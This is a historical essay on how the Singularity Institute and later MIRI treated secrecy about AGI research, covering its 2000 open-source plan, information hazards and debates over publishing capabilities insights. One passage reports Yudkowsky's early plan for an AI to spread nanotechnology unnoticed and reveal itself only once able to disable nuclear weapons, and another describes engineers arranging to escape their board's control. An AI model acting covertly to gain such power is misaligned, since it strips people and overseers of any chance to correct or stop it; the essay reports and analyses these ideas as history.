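# Secrecy about AGI research at the Singularity Institute, from its first plans to MIRI's nondisclosure policy

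## What was the Singularity Institute, and what could it have kept secret?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity that set out in 2000 to build a machine that would be more intelligent than any human and would benefit humanity. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its staff came to believe that they should keep some ideas about building such a machine to themselves, and in 2018 MIRI made nondisclosure the default for much of its research. "Secrecy" can mean quite different things in this history.

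### The organisation

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That January, Yudkowsky had proposed a nonprofit to bring about the "Singularity", by which he meant using technology to create smarter-than-human intelligence (*The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky 2000). He expected the nonprofit to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor.

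The institute stayed small for years. According to Timelines Wiki, a volunteer coordinator started in September 2002 and an executive director only in March 2004. A fundraising drive in the winter of 2005–06, led by the investor Peter Thiel, matched donations up to $100,000. Notes on the staff from February 2011, on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2011), describe two people trying to place the group's ideas in academic publications, two more writing for a conference on AI, and another running a fellows programme. More than ten years after its founding, the institute still had no team to build the machine, and one staff member was going to the same conference in the hope of making contacts for a Friendly AI team "down the line".

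The Institute's declared purpose was nonetheless to build AI. On Form 990, the return that American charities file each year, it gave its aim as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006. Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, told a mailing list on 8 April that the tax authorities had granted the Institute charitable status. He also sent a longer notice to a nanotechnology group. That notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives the long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the program that becomes the first AI to surpass humans. A charity that means to build a technology will have designs it could keep secret, and one of them might eventually work, whereas a charity that only warns people about the technology has few technical secrets to keep.

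The Institute changed its name to MIRI on 30 January 2013. The month before, it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and as part of the deal it agreed to stop using a name that people could confuse with the buyer's. MIRI (2013) said it also chose the new name because researchers had told it that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. By then it had also passed its rationality teaching to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which left it with only research. From here on, "the Institute" means the organisation before the change of name and "MIRI" means the organisation after it.

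### What it wanted to build

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess or filtering mail. The Institute planned to reach AGI indirectly, by writing a seed AI, a program that starts out below the human level but can redesign itself. It would use the intelligence gained from each redesign to redesign itself again, until it was more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

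How fast AI might surpass human ability was an open question. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought it possible that AIs would move far past the human level very quickly by human standards, because a program can improve itself and add hardware, and because transistors run much faster than neurons. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it that happens too fast for others to catch up or intervene.

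If such a takeoff is possible, the goals of the first system to go through it matter enormously. Under Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI, an AI that can make plans in the real world should act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them, however far it advances. A Friendly AI is therefore one whose goals are good for humanity and remain good while it rewrites itself.

An example of the opposite is an AI given the job of settling the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. More computing power helps with the proof, so the AI turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware and wipes out humanity in the process. It does this because its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about, not out of malice or stupidity. Yudkowsky presented the example as one a sceptic might raise, and answered it. He argued that everyone who hears the story knows at once that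 the outcome is bad, so people must already have the knowledge needed to judge such cases, and an AI that fully understood that knowledge might avoid the mistake. He hoped to work out how to get it into a machine.

### Five kinds of information

An organisation with these aims could keep at least five kinds of thing to itself.

The most obvious thing the Institute could have kept secret is a capabilities insight, an idea that makes AI more powerful, or makes a powerful AI easier to build, whatever the AI's goals. In its first year, the Institute believed it had one. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the founding, Yudkowsky reported that a better understanding of seed AI "may make it possible" to develop one with fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder. If he was right, the same understanding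 would have helped anyone else build a seed AI with fewer resources, including people with no interest in Friendliness. He also referred readers to the reasoning in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a technical document that was on the web.

Alignment insights are ideas that make it easier to give an AI the goals its builders intend. (The word "alignment" came later; the Institute called this work Friendly AI research.) *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length work on how to design a benevolent goal system, is an example, or at least an attempt at one. The Institute published it in June 2001 and asked academics and futurists for comments.

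The two can be hard to tell apart. *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), a public list of open problems by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute from that year, describes a case where work on one would advance the other. One way to find out what humanity really wants might be to copy some human minds into computers and let them think about it at high speed. But he warned that the research needed to copy a mind could first produce a dangerous AI modelled on the brain.

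Muehlhauser's list includes a short version, by Daniel Dewey, of the argument that AI is dangerous. In Dewey's version, hardware and software keep improving, and human intelligence is nowhere near the upper limit. Most AIs would have reason to make themselves more intelligent, so an intelligence explosion is very likely. Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AI will not share them unless someone devotes considerable resources to building them in. The default outcome is therefore bad. Someone could accept every step of this argument without learning anything about how to build a seed AI.

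Like any charity, the Singularity Institute had plans and finances, which it could disclose without disclosing its research. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that donors would match gifts up to $115,000, and that most of the money from the sale of the Summit would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than daily operations. An outsider could learn that the Institute wanted such a team and had money for it without learning what the team would work on.

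The last kind consists of ideas that might harm the person who learns them, without anyone building or misusing anything. Bostrom (2011) gives two examples in *Information Hazards*. A mother on her deathbed is extremely distressed to hear that her son has been killed. A blackmailer with compromising material on someone can't extort anything until his target knows that he has it.

In April 2012, Muehlhauser asked in *AI Risk & Opportunity* which open problems were safe to discuss, and one of the topics he wondered about was acausal trade. This is a supposed form of bargaining between agents who cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. He didn't name the harm, but it might arise if an agent could gain power over people only once they had reasoned about its demands. Like the blackmailer's target, they would then be better off not having started.

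### The Institute's attitude to each

The Singularity Institute spread the argument that AI is dangerous as widely as it could. In the 2001 notice, it already said it was beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI" to other AI projects. It was also fairly open about its plans and money, as one would expect of an organization that relied on donations, and it put a strategic plan on its website in 2011.

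Technical work had no single rule on secrecy, even within alignment research. The clearest statement comes from mid-2012, when Muehlhauser (2012) wrote in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* that "Much of the technical research agenda should be kept secret", and compared it to the DNA of a synthesized supervirus. He added that some of the agenda was safe to explain, so that a broad community of researchers could help with it. His list of safe problems included new versions of Solomonoff induction (an idealised mathematical method of prediction), ways to derive a goal function from realistic models of how people decide, formal accounts of what people would want on reflection, and economic models of how quickly a self-improving system might take off.

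That proposal also shows why an unpublished result was not necessarily a secret. Muehlhauser had first suggested the document as an intern in April 2011, and more than a year later nobody had written it. He estimated that it would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other contributors. This was a large commitment for an organisation of that size, and it was needed even for the problems he thought harmless.

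Not everyone agreed about which problems were harmless. In the comments under the proposal, one sceptical reader objected that a goal function defined over real things in the world would be a step towards "robot apocalypse", since the AI designs of the day were safe precisely because they lacked one. The reader doubted that the Institute would succeed, but the objection is reasonable, and it implies that a problem on the safe list was dangerous. A method for making an AI pursue exactly what its builders specify is an alignment insight if they specify well, but it could lead to an AI that consumes the Solar System if they specify badly.

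Another reader, writing after the change of name, was "uncomfortable" and asked whether MIRI had revised its stance on "self-censoring", and whether there were similar organisations that "censor differently or don't censor". The discomfort is understandable, but "censor" doesn't quite describe what Muehlhauser had proposed. Withholding one's own work, as a laboratory does when it doesn't publish a design, is different from stopping other people from discussing acausal trade, and needs a different justification. Many disputes about the Institute's secrecy come from failing to make distinctions like this. A critic who has the hidden part of the research agenda in mind and a defender who points to the many published warnings about AI can both be right without answering each other.

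### Information hazards

The usual name for the general worry, "information hazard", comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. His 2011 paper defined such a hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He set aside false information, though it can also do damage.

Bostrom made the definition broad because he was drawing up a catalogue. Several of his entries fit the kinds of information above. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb is enough to guide a competent physicist. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field leads to capabilities with bad consequences, whether or not a particular enemy is waiting to exploit them. A capabilities insight could be either. An attention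 hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. By that standard, even the argument that AI is dangerous carries some risk, since a listener may mainly conclude that AI will be powerful. The mother on her deathbed illustrates a psychological reaction hazard.

The term "information hazard" therefore covers both a bomb design and a piece of sad news, and later usage is just as broad. The entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety, gives as examples a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes people great mental harm. The reasons for withholding the first have very little to do with the reasons for withholding the second. Calling information hazardous also doesn't settle whether to withhold it. Bostrom declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits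 of information, and he thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. He also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people infer that a hidden idea must be valuable.

The Institute's habit of keeping technical work in-house is older than the term "information hazard". The Forum's entry credits Bostrom with coining the term in 2011, but a draft by Bostrom (2009), also titled *Information Hazards*, already has the same definition. About nine years before that draft, the Institute had set aside the open-source plan of 1999–2000 in favour of a private research team. Yudkowsky's stated reason, in his note on that change, was that a seed AI now seemed to need few enough resources for a small team to build. He did not mention any danger in publishing.

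## Did the Institute start out open?

The plan was open, but the Institute hardly had time to follow it. Timelines Wiki dates version 1.0 of *The Plan to Singularity* to 1 January 2000, almost seven months before the Institute was founded. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a short announcement sent to a mailing list on the day of release, described the plan as a way to reach the Singularity by using open-source AI development to start an AI industry, and gave 2010 as the target date. By 1 September, five weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete.

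### The case for open source

That date explains much of the plan. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, would lead to weapons that might kill everyone, and he thought there was an even chance it would arrive by 2010. At the existing rate of progress, he expected AI around 2020. He thought humanity would either destroy itself or invent better minds, so AI had to arrive ten years sooner.

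Yudkowsky doubted that one organisation could build a mind on its own. Earlier AI researchers had hoped that a few simple principles would be enough, given a lot of hardware or knowledge, but he expected a mind to need a great deal of original design. He thought a group working alone would use up its money on a few simple algorithms and rudimentary tools. So he planned to make the core of the system, which he called Aicore, open source. Anyone could have the program and its source code for free, and volunteers could send in changes, as they did for the Linux operating system.

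He argued that every good idea drains resources in a closed project, because the staff have to build it, while a good enough idea in an open project attracts programmers who want to work on it. Users also find bugs and suggest designs that the core team has missed. He did not want venture capital because an investor would probably insist on a proprietary design. The project would then have roughly ten full-time developers instead of one full-time developer and roughly a thousand volunteers. He predicted that "the planet will probably have fried" by the time such a company had made its money and could turn to the real project.

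The scheme also depended on a theory that an AI's mind could be divided into a core and modules. Yudkowsky compared the core, Aicore, to the protocols underneath the Web, and the AI's knowledge to the Web's content. Each module would cover a domain such as chess or cash-flow analysis, and outsiders could write one without redesigning the core. He pointed out that an AI built on very simple algorithms could not be divided this way, so the open-source strategy would not have suited it. Companies could write modules for profit and keep their own code closed. The rule of openness covered only projects on the direct path to the Singularity.

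A thousand volunteers was an optimistic figure, and Yudkowsky knew they would not come at once. Volunteers need a program they can run, and he thought an AI would take a lot of work before it did anything interesting. He did not expect a substantial user base for about four years. Until then, a small staff would do the design, with Yudkowsky as the developer of Aicore. So the argument for openness was mostly about speed, and even by his own account the early years would look much like a private project.

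### Giving the ideas away

Yudkowsky worried that other people might patent their inventions. An American patent lasts 20 years, so if someone patented an algorithm that every mind needs, the patent would outlast his deadline. His answer was partly moral. He had already given away the ideas in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which first appeared in 1998, and he promised to do the same with the ideas behind Aicore and Flare, a programming language he was designing for Aicore. In return, anyone who built on those ideas had to let the two projects use the results.

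He hoped to enforce the bargain with a licence he called "patentleft". The name comes from "copyleft", the practice of keeping the copyright in a program and using its licence to require others to pass the program on freely. Under patentleft, a company that wrote a module using Aicore would automatically give open-source projects the right to use any patent on that module. The company could still sell its product and take credit for the invention.

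Yudkowsky even thought it morally acceptable for a company to hide an algorithm in compiled code, which people cannot easily read, and so force the Aicore project to reinvent it. He objected only if the company then used a patent to forbid the reinvention. He expected a secret to delay the project but not to stop it, because he was relying on what the later debate called independent rediscovery.

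### A check on the board

Yudkowsky's other argument for openness was based on a "nightmare scenario" in which the engineers have a working seed AI and tell the Institute's board that they are almost ready to run it. The board consists of funders who liked the sound of the Singularity but never really adjusted to the idea. They lose their nerve, or start to meddle with the design and demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

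To guard against this, he wanted the engineers to be able to leave and take the project with them. Since the code would be open, the board could not withhold it. Employment contracts would let the staff resign together without penalty. The Institute would also publish its accounts, its salaries and anything else that would not hurt anyone, so that a new organisation could copy the old one. Some information, such as lists of contacts, would have to stay internal, but departing staff could take it with them. He suggested that ten or more staff might have to ask jointly for information that someone might abuse.

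Yudkowsky acknowledged that leaving would not be easy for the engineers. The old Institute would keep its name and web address, and they would need to persuade at least one major funder. The board would still control their pay from day to day, but the possibility of a split would limit how badly it could behave. He concluded more generally that secrecy "usually serves nobody but the people holding the secret", and often not even them.

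This is a striking line from the founder of an organisation that later made nondisclosure its default, but the check was meant to protect the engineers from the board and gave others little protection from the engineers. Yudkowsky considered the deepest questions about the AI to be engineering questions. He did not want them decided by governments or by a vote, whether among his supporters or across the whole planet. An outsider who thought the engineers were about to make a terrible mistake could have read and copied the code, but could not have stopped them from running it.

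### What Yudkowsky wanted to keep quiet

The plan was least open about politics. In his section on publicity, Yudkowsky wrote that the safest route to the Singularity was one where Silicon Valley was enthusiastic and almost nobody else was paying attention. On that route, politicians would not interfere, television would not cover the subject, and the companies that rented out supercomputers would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program.

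He thought this route was probably closed, because the Singularity was too powerful an idea to stay within a small group. If his side did not spread it, someone else would, so he saw no point in toning down the advanced websites, though introductory material might need more care. A magazine article for newcomers could leave out the most alarming possibilities, as long as it contained no lies and readers who went on to the full account would not feel deceived. This was a choice of emphasis, since the full account was on the Web for anyone who followed the links.

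He did withhold some details about possible government opposition. He wrote that a few plausible laws could force the project to move to Australia or even China, but saw "no need to be more specific about" them. He probably didn't list them because that would have helped anyone who wanted to pass such a law. If so, this is an early example of withholding an idea because an opponent might use it, although the idea concerned legislation and not AI. He also wanted backups of the project's materials overseas, and for the organisers to bear in mind that they might one day have to go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code.

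The most important secret was to be the launch. Anyone could have read the project's core code, but almost nobody would have known when the final program was about to run. In earlier drafts of the plan, that program would have run on computers all over the Internet. Yudkowsky dropped this largely because it would have exposed the project to public protest and regulation. Under the published plan, the team would "quietly" rent the best hardware available. The AI would quickly become superhuman and develop nanotechnology. Its machines would spread unnoticed, and the AI would reveal itself only once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.

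*The Singularitarian Principles*, a companion document that Yudkowsky first published on the same day as the plan, gives a reason for taking the final step privately. It describes a world with an AI on every personal computer, where programmers openly discuss how to bring about that step. If the step happens in public and takes any time, "It'll be a madhouse", because everyone who takes the Singularity seriously will try to influence it. An open-source AI industry seems very likely to produce this world. The plan partly addressed this problem, since Yudkowsky thought that building the final seed AI might require "a centralized effort".

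### The private team

Yudkowsky later added a note at the top of the plan that kept little except this last stage. He wrote that starting an AI industry might now be unnecessary and that the Institute did not "currently plan" to develop by an open-source method. He replaced the original timeline, which had fourteen steps from a first version of Flare to superhuman AI, with three stages of a seed AI, all designed by a private research team.

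His reason for the change, that a seed AI now seemed cheaper to build, fits his original argument. He had wanted thousands of outsiders because he thought building a mind was too big a job for one group. If a small team could do the work in time, there was much less reason to recruit them. His reasoning doesn't imply that openness would do harm. It doesn't imply secrecy either, since a private team can publish everything it learns.

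The argument about the board, however, still applies when development is cheaper, because a board that loses its nerve is as much a problem for a small project as for a large one. It might be a bigger problem without open code, since engineers who resigned might have to leave their work behind. In the note, Yudkowsky marked the sections on setting up an institute as obsolete and did not name another safeguard to replace open code.

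Yudkowsky probably changed his mind between May and September 2000. According to Timelines Wiki, which cites his own version history, he marked much of the plan obsolete on 1 September because the Institute had been formed and the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* had caused "fundamental shifts in AI strategy". He had "rushed out" a first release of that version on 18 May. The exact wording of the note is harder to date. It mentions the founding of the Institute, so he wrote it after 27 July 2000, but he could have added the sentence about open source at any time until 25 April 2001, when he last modified the file.

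Yudkowsky had just published online the ideas that persuaded him he could do without the public.

### Tymes's objection

The Institute's followers were still discussing the question in April 2001. On the 19th, Arctic Fox (2001) sent a mailing-list message, *Re*, that linked to recent discussions of an open-source seed AI and quoted a long appeal to Yudkowsky from another participant, Adrian Tymes. Tymes thought the system had promise, but he accused Yudkowsky of publishing the grand plan while keeping the development specifications to himself. He warned that a project run this way was very unlikely ever to produce anything.

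Tymes argued from his own experience of building complex systems. In theory one person could build such a system, he said, but it would take practically forever. Anyone who wanted to see it finished had to publish notes detailed enough for a stranger to build it, so that others could help. Publishing would also benefit the author, because an idea that stays in one person's head can seem much better organised than it is. Tymes admitted that he had fooled himself in this way on earlier projects. He thought even incomplete notes were worth posting, since they would show what was missing.

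Tymes gave the example of a calculator for plasma engines that he had once posted. He noticed an error in the equation for converting power to heat only after posting it, and as far as he knew, nobody else had found it. This is an odd example for his purpose, because the readers contributed nothing, at least directly. It is good evidence that writing something up for other people helps the author see mistakes, but a private team that wrote careful notes for its own members could get much of the same benefit. The stronger part of his case is the need for more people, an argument Yudkowsky had made himself in the plan.

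Tymes also thought the timing mattered, because the project was getting sudden publicity and people who could make it real might get in touch within days. If Yudkowsky quickly gave them all the details, the result might be a Friendly AI between 2005 and 2010, rather than an unfriendly one in 2030 or later. Tymes put the chance that this choice would make the difference at a few per cent at best. He saw delay as the dangerous option and never considered that the wrong people might use the notes.

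Yudkowsky kept the note about a private team when he last modified the plan, six days after Arctic Fox's message. That doesn't prove that he was hiding a finished design. He had described Aicore's first version in the plan as "simply an idea" that would take about a month to turn into a design, and another month to write up for the Web. For Flare, he had more than half a megabyte of notes but no publishable account of them. Some of the specifications that Tymes wanted may not have existed in a form that a stranger could use.

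### When danger became a reason

Yudkowsky had considered what other people might do with his ideas, and the risk he took seriously was commercial. He was reluctant to describe Flare before it was ready, because someone might release a crippled version and spoil the market for the real one. He had no such fear about AI. He wrote in the plan that anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore without his help, whatever he posted on the Web, "is bright enough to do their own navigation", by which he meant the skill of choosing between possible futures.

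If that is right, publishing is safe, because anyone able to misuse the ideas would be too wise to do so. But it is a large assumption, and it fits poorly with one of his own rules in the same document, that in any large group at least one person will take the action you are worried about. Anyone who argues that insights into AI are too dangerous to publish has to reject the assumption, because the argument depends on there being people who could build a powerful AI and would still do it badly.

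The case for secrecy also depends on powerful AI being dangerous in the wrong hands, and in early 2000 Yudkowsky was less worried about this than he later became. He wrote then that humanity could not afford to be "picky, at all", about what kind of Singularity it got, since the alternative was probably destruction by nanotechnology. Timelines Wiki dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. Before that, he would have had less reason to mind if a stranger used his ideas to build one first.

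By June 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky was arguing that an AI's benevolence depends partly on its design. Yet the Institute was still publishing technical work. In May 2001 it had released *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a short book's worth of theory about how a seed AI might work, and a draft of another theoretical paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, followed in April 2002. If the ideas in these documents were sound, some of them were capabilities insights. The Institute also launched an open-source project in July 2001, but only for its programming language, Flare, and cancelled it in 2003.

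The Institute had given up open-source development by the spring of 2001, but it continued to publish theory for at least another year. Believing that AI could be dangerous did not by itself stop it from publishing. By Muehlhauser's proposal in mid-2012, danger had clearly become a reason to withhold research. The texts of 2000–2002 do not show when this changed.

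## Why would publishing an insight about AGI be dangerous?

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky placed the turning point in late 2002. He recalled looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realizing what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He decided that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. This is a recollection from six years later, and it concerns building an AI. Showing that publishing ideas about one is also dangerous requires several more steps.

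### The argument in six premises

Most of the steps appear in things Yudkowsky wrote between 2004 and 2008, usually for some other purpose. Readers had trouble finding even the argument that AGI itself was dangerous. Ben Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding "a clear logical argument" for it, and that anyone who wanted one had to construct it. Goertzel was an AGI researcher himself and knew the literature. The case against publishing is longer still:

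1. AGI depends on a modest number of deep insights. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights".
2. An AI with arbitrary goals is easier to build than a Friendly one. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described four ways to build one that would kill everybody.
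3. Friendly AI research is itself AGI research, so its results help careless builders too. Yudkowsky asserted the first half of this in 2008, in a reply to the AI researcher Shane Legg.
4. After a hard takeoff there is no second try. The same list of positions from 2008 contains the warning that "a single misstep could be fatal".
5. A withheld insight stays unknown for long enough to matter. Yudkowsky gave this some support in 2008, when he argued that a careless builder can be only so clever.
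6. Nobody can undo a publication. This is a plain fact about information, not anyone's theory.

If all six premises are true, publishing a deep insight permanently helps people who would probably use it to build something lethal, while secrecy keeps it from them for a useful length of time. The premises still don't show that one should never publish, because they leave out the good that publishing does, which may outweigh the harm.

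### Does AGI depend on a few ideas?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI.)

Hanson's main example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, this team should have raced ahead of everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also need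 "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

If AI is like this, publishing one insight does little harm because a careless builder still lacks thousands of others, so withholding it does little good.

Near the end of the debate, Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which makes a system twice as effective. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million, which he thought was "nowhere near enough" for one project to take over the world. In a later comment, he estimated that an AI would have to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person to do so, because there are roughly 10^10 people. That is about 33 doublings from human level, and Hanson presumed that the AI would start far below that level.

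But this calculation is about takeover, and the case for secrecy requires less than that. An idea that doubled the effectiveness of every careless project in the world might be well worth hiding even if a hard takeoff needed thirty more like it.

Yudkowsky did not really defend his side of the question. He said he was listing his positions "without justifying them", and he admitted that he had hardly addressed the point about deep insights on the blog. His example of such an insight was the Bayes net, a way of representing causes and effects as a network of probabilities. On a walk a few days earlier, he had been asking how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty".

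Yudkowsky's best evidence in his debate with Hanson comes from biology. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a similar design, yet humans are far more powerful. So a small change in design can make an enormous difference to ability. But natural selection may have produced that change through a great many small adjustments, as Hanson would expect, rather than through an idea somebody could write down in a paper.

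Hanson also asked what Yudkowsky knew that other researchers didn't: "If he has such revolutionary clues, why can't he tell us?" A believer in secrecy could answer that a clue good enough to convince an expert might also be good enough to help that expert build AGI. But if the people who have deep insights won't show them to anyone, outsiders can't check whether such insights exist and have to take the first premise on trust.

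There is now evidence that neither man had in 2008. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines how much improvements in algorithms have reduced the computing needed to train a language model, a system that learns to predict text, to a given standard. The baseline is the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. At the scale of computing available in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, all the improvements together are estimated to have reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 3,360.

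Most of that 3,360-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, which accounts for a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text, known as Chinchilla, gives another 3.7, and improvements whose benefit is the same at every scale give 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the natural way to compare them is by logarithms, and on that measure the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gain (log 352 divided by log 3,360).

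This looks much more like Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson's. But it should not be given too much weight, because the total is extrapolated from smaller experiments, and moving from an LSTM to a Transformer changes several things at once.

The study also covers text prediction, not AGI. It leaves out the work on data, chips and software that went into the same systems, where one would expect to find many of Hanson's small improvements. An earlier estimate put algorithmic progress over ten years at a factor of 22,000. If that figure is right, a factor of between six and seven is still unexplained.

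On either estimate, ideas did far more than better chips. Moore's Law, the tendency of chips to double in power every two years or so, would give a factor of only 32 in ten years. This comparison ignores the growth in spending on computers.

The gains depend on scale, which makes it harder to decide what to withhold. In small experiments, all the improvements together came to a factor of only about 7.9. A small institute without large computers could therefore have a very important idea and see only a modest benefit from it. It would have to decide whether to publish before it could tell how important the idea was.

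Yudkowsky's list also contains a tension. He expected the default unfriendly AI to come from "researchers with shallow insights", and thought that a Friendly AI required deep insight. If careless builders can succeed with shallow insights, they can build AGI without a deep one, though publishing it might still help them succeed some years earlier. The danger is then mostly that unfriendly AI would arrive sooner, so it matters how long the insight would otherwise have stayed secret.

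### Is a dangerous AI easier to build?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is mainly about what a Friendly AI should want, but it begins with the difficulty of building one. Yudkowsky thought the builders needed a way to keep the AI's goals fixed while it rewrote itself, and something nice for it to do. The hard part was designing a framework for its goals that did not "automatically wipe out the human species". For instance, an AI that learned to make humans smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces.

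Killing everyone was "the easier problem", and he gave four ways to do it:

- A builder could try things until a few of them worked, perhaps without understanding why, and tack them together into a system that improved itself.
- He could use a method such as directed evolution, which relies on chance and does not hold the system's goal steady.
- He could have a rigorous theory of self-improvement that preserved the goal exactly, and then choose a goal that did not do what he thought it did.
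- He could use brute force. As computers improve, blind search takes less and less brilliance, whereas more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendly AI.

Building a Friendly AI can't be easier than building an AGI of some kind, since every Friendly AI is an AGI, but how much harder it is remains uncertain. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, MIRI's side still treated this as an open question. One speaker wanted to know how much extra "optimization power", roughly the effort of searching for a good design, it takes to get from AGI to Friendly AI. He expected to learn this by trying to build the systems, not from "a philosopher's chair".

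An insight that is useful to everyone does the most harm when careful builders have much more work left than careless ones. The careful builders may still finish first if they need only an extra month, but they almost certainly won't if they need an extra twenty years.

But a large gap is also an argument for sharing, because if someone else is going to build the first AGI, a safety idea is useful only if that person has it. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Institute's strategy, accepts that an AGI without a friendliness requirement is likely to beat a provably friendly one. It recommends that the Institute offer theoretical insights to other researchers to help them with their own safety mechanisms.

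The four routes also differ in how far secrecy could block them. Publishing a rigorous theory of self-improvement would greatly help a careless builder who wanted one, and he could then use it to build an AGI with the wrong goal. Brute force needs very little theory, so secrecy would not prevent it.

### Does Friendly AI research help careless builders?

Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, raised his objection in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood it, Yudkowsky planned to find an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky because people who try to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important. He also thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so they were unlikely to be first.

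Yudkowsky replied that the two problems can't be separated in this way. He described problems in Friendly AI as AGI problems "in which large sections of the solution space have been crossed out as unstable". He added: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI."

He was defending the order of his research and said nothing about publishing it, but his reply has a consequence for publishing. If builders can't add good goals at the end as a separate part, much of the work on a Friendly AI must concern how the whole mind operates. A paper on how an AI can rewrite itself without losing its goals would then raise the same worry as the goal functions on Muehlhauser's safe list, since it would also help someone with terrible goals.

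How much he gains depends on the result. A proof that some family of designs is unstable might save him from a mistake, if he believes it, but a working design for a stable mind would give him much more. So the premise is plausible for some Friendly AI research, but "FAI problems are AGI problems" doesn't show that every result in the field is a capabilities insight.

Legg was not persuaded. He saw Yudkowsky's team as one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it, because that was probably the one that would matter. Most of the AI researchers he spoke to thought the idea of AGI safety was nuts. He would rather someone switched on a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one whose builders had not considered safety at all.

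Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought that such half measures were worthless, and compared the problem to guessing a 150-bit key when the first 100 bits are known. Finding ten more bits improves the odds of guessing the rest about a thousandfold, from one in 2^50 to one in 2^40, but that is still only about one in a trillion. Yudkowsky praised the comment and joked that he had wondered who was channelling him.

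This disagreement matters a good deal for secrecy, although neither man was discussing it. If Nesov is right, a partial safety insight does almost nothing to make a careless builder safer, and any help it gives him in building AGI only does harm. If Legg is right, the same insight saves some lives in expectation, and withholding it gives up that benefit. The key analogy doesn't settle the matter because it assumes that AGI, like a key, either works completely or doesn't work at all, which is what they disagreed about.

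### Would there be a second try?

Yudkowsky thought that engineers would not be able to learn from their failures with AGI as they normally do, and he explained why in *What I Think, If Not Why*. In what he called the default case, an AI becomes able to improve itself and does so haphazardly. The changes make it more capable, but some of them may also alter its values. Eventually it is intelligent enough to guarantee that its values will survive further changes, and they are then fixed forever. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* compares the builder's position to stepping on ground that may hide a landmine, where even many clever arguments for taking the step would not affect whether a mine explodes.

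If this is right, the danger grows with the number of people able to try building AGI, because a single careless builder could cause a failure that no one survives. If failures were survivable, researchers could publish an idea, see what went wrong and become more careful.

Yudkowsky's argument that takeoff would be fast begins with the fact that a 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He thought the number of operations needed for takeoff was unlikely to fall within this narrow range, so an AI that takes off at all would probably need either less than a week or more than a century. In the second case, a faster AI would overtake it. He called this "a pretty naive version" of the story, and it is naive because it treats weeks and years as having no special importance. Experiments and chip factories operate on human timescales, so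 an AI that depended on them might well need between a week and a century to take off.

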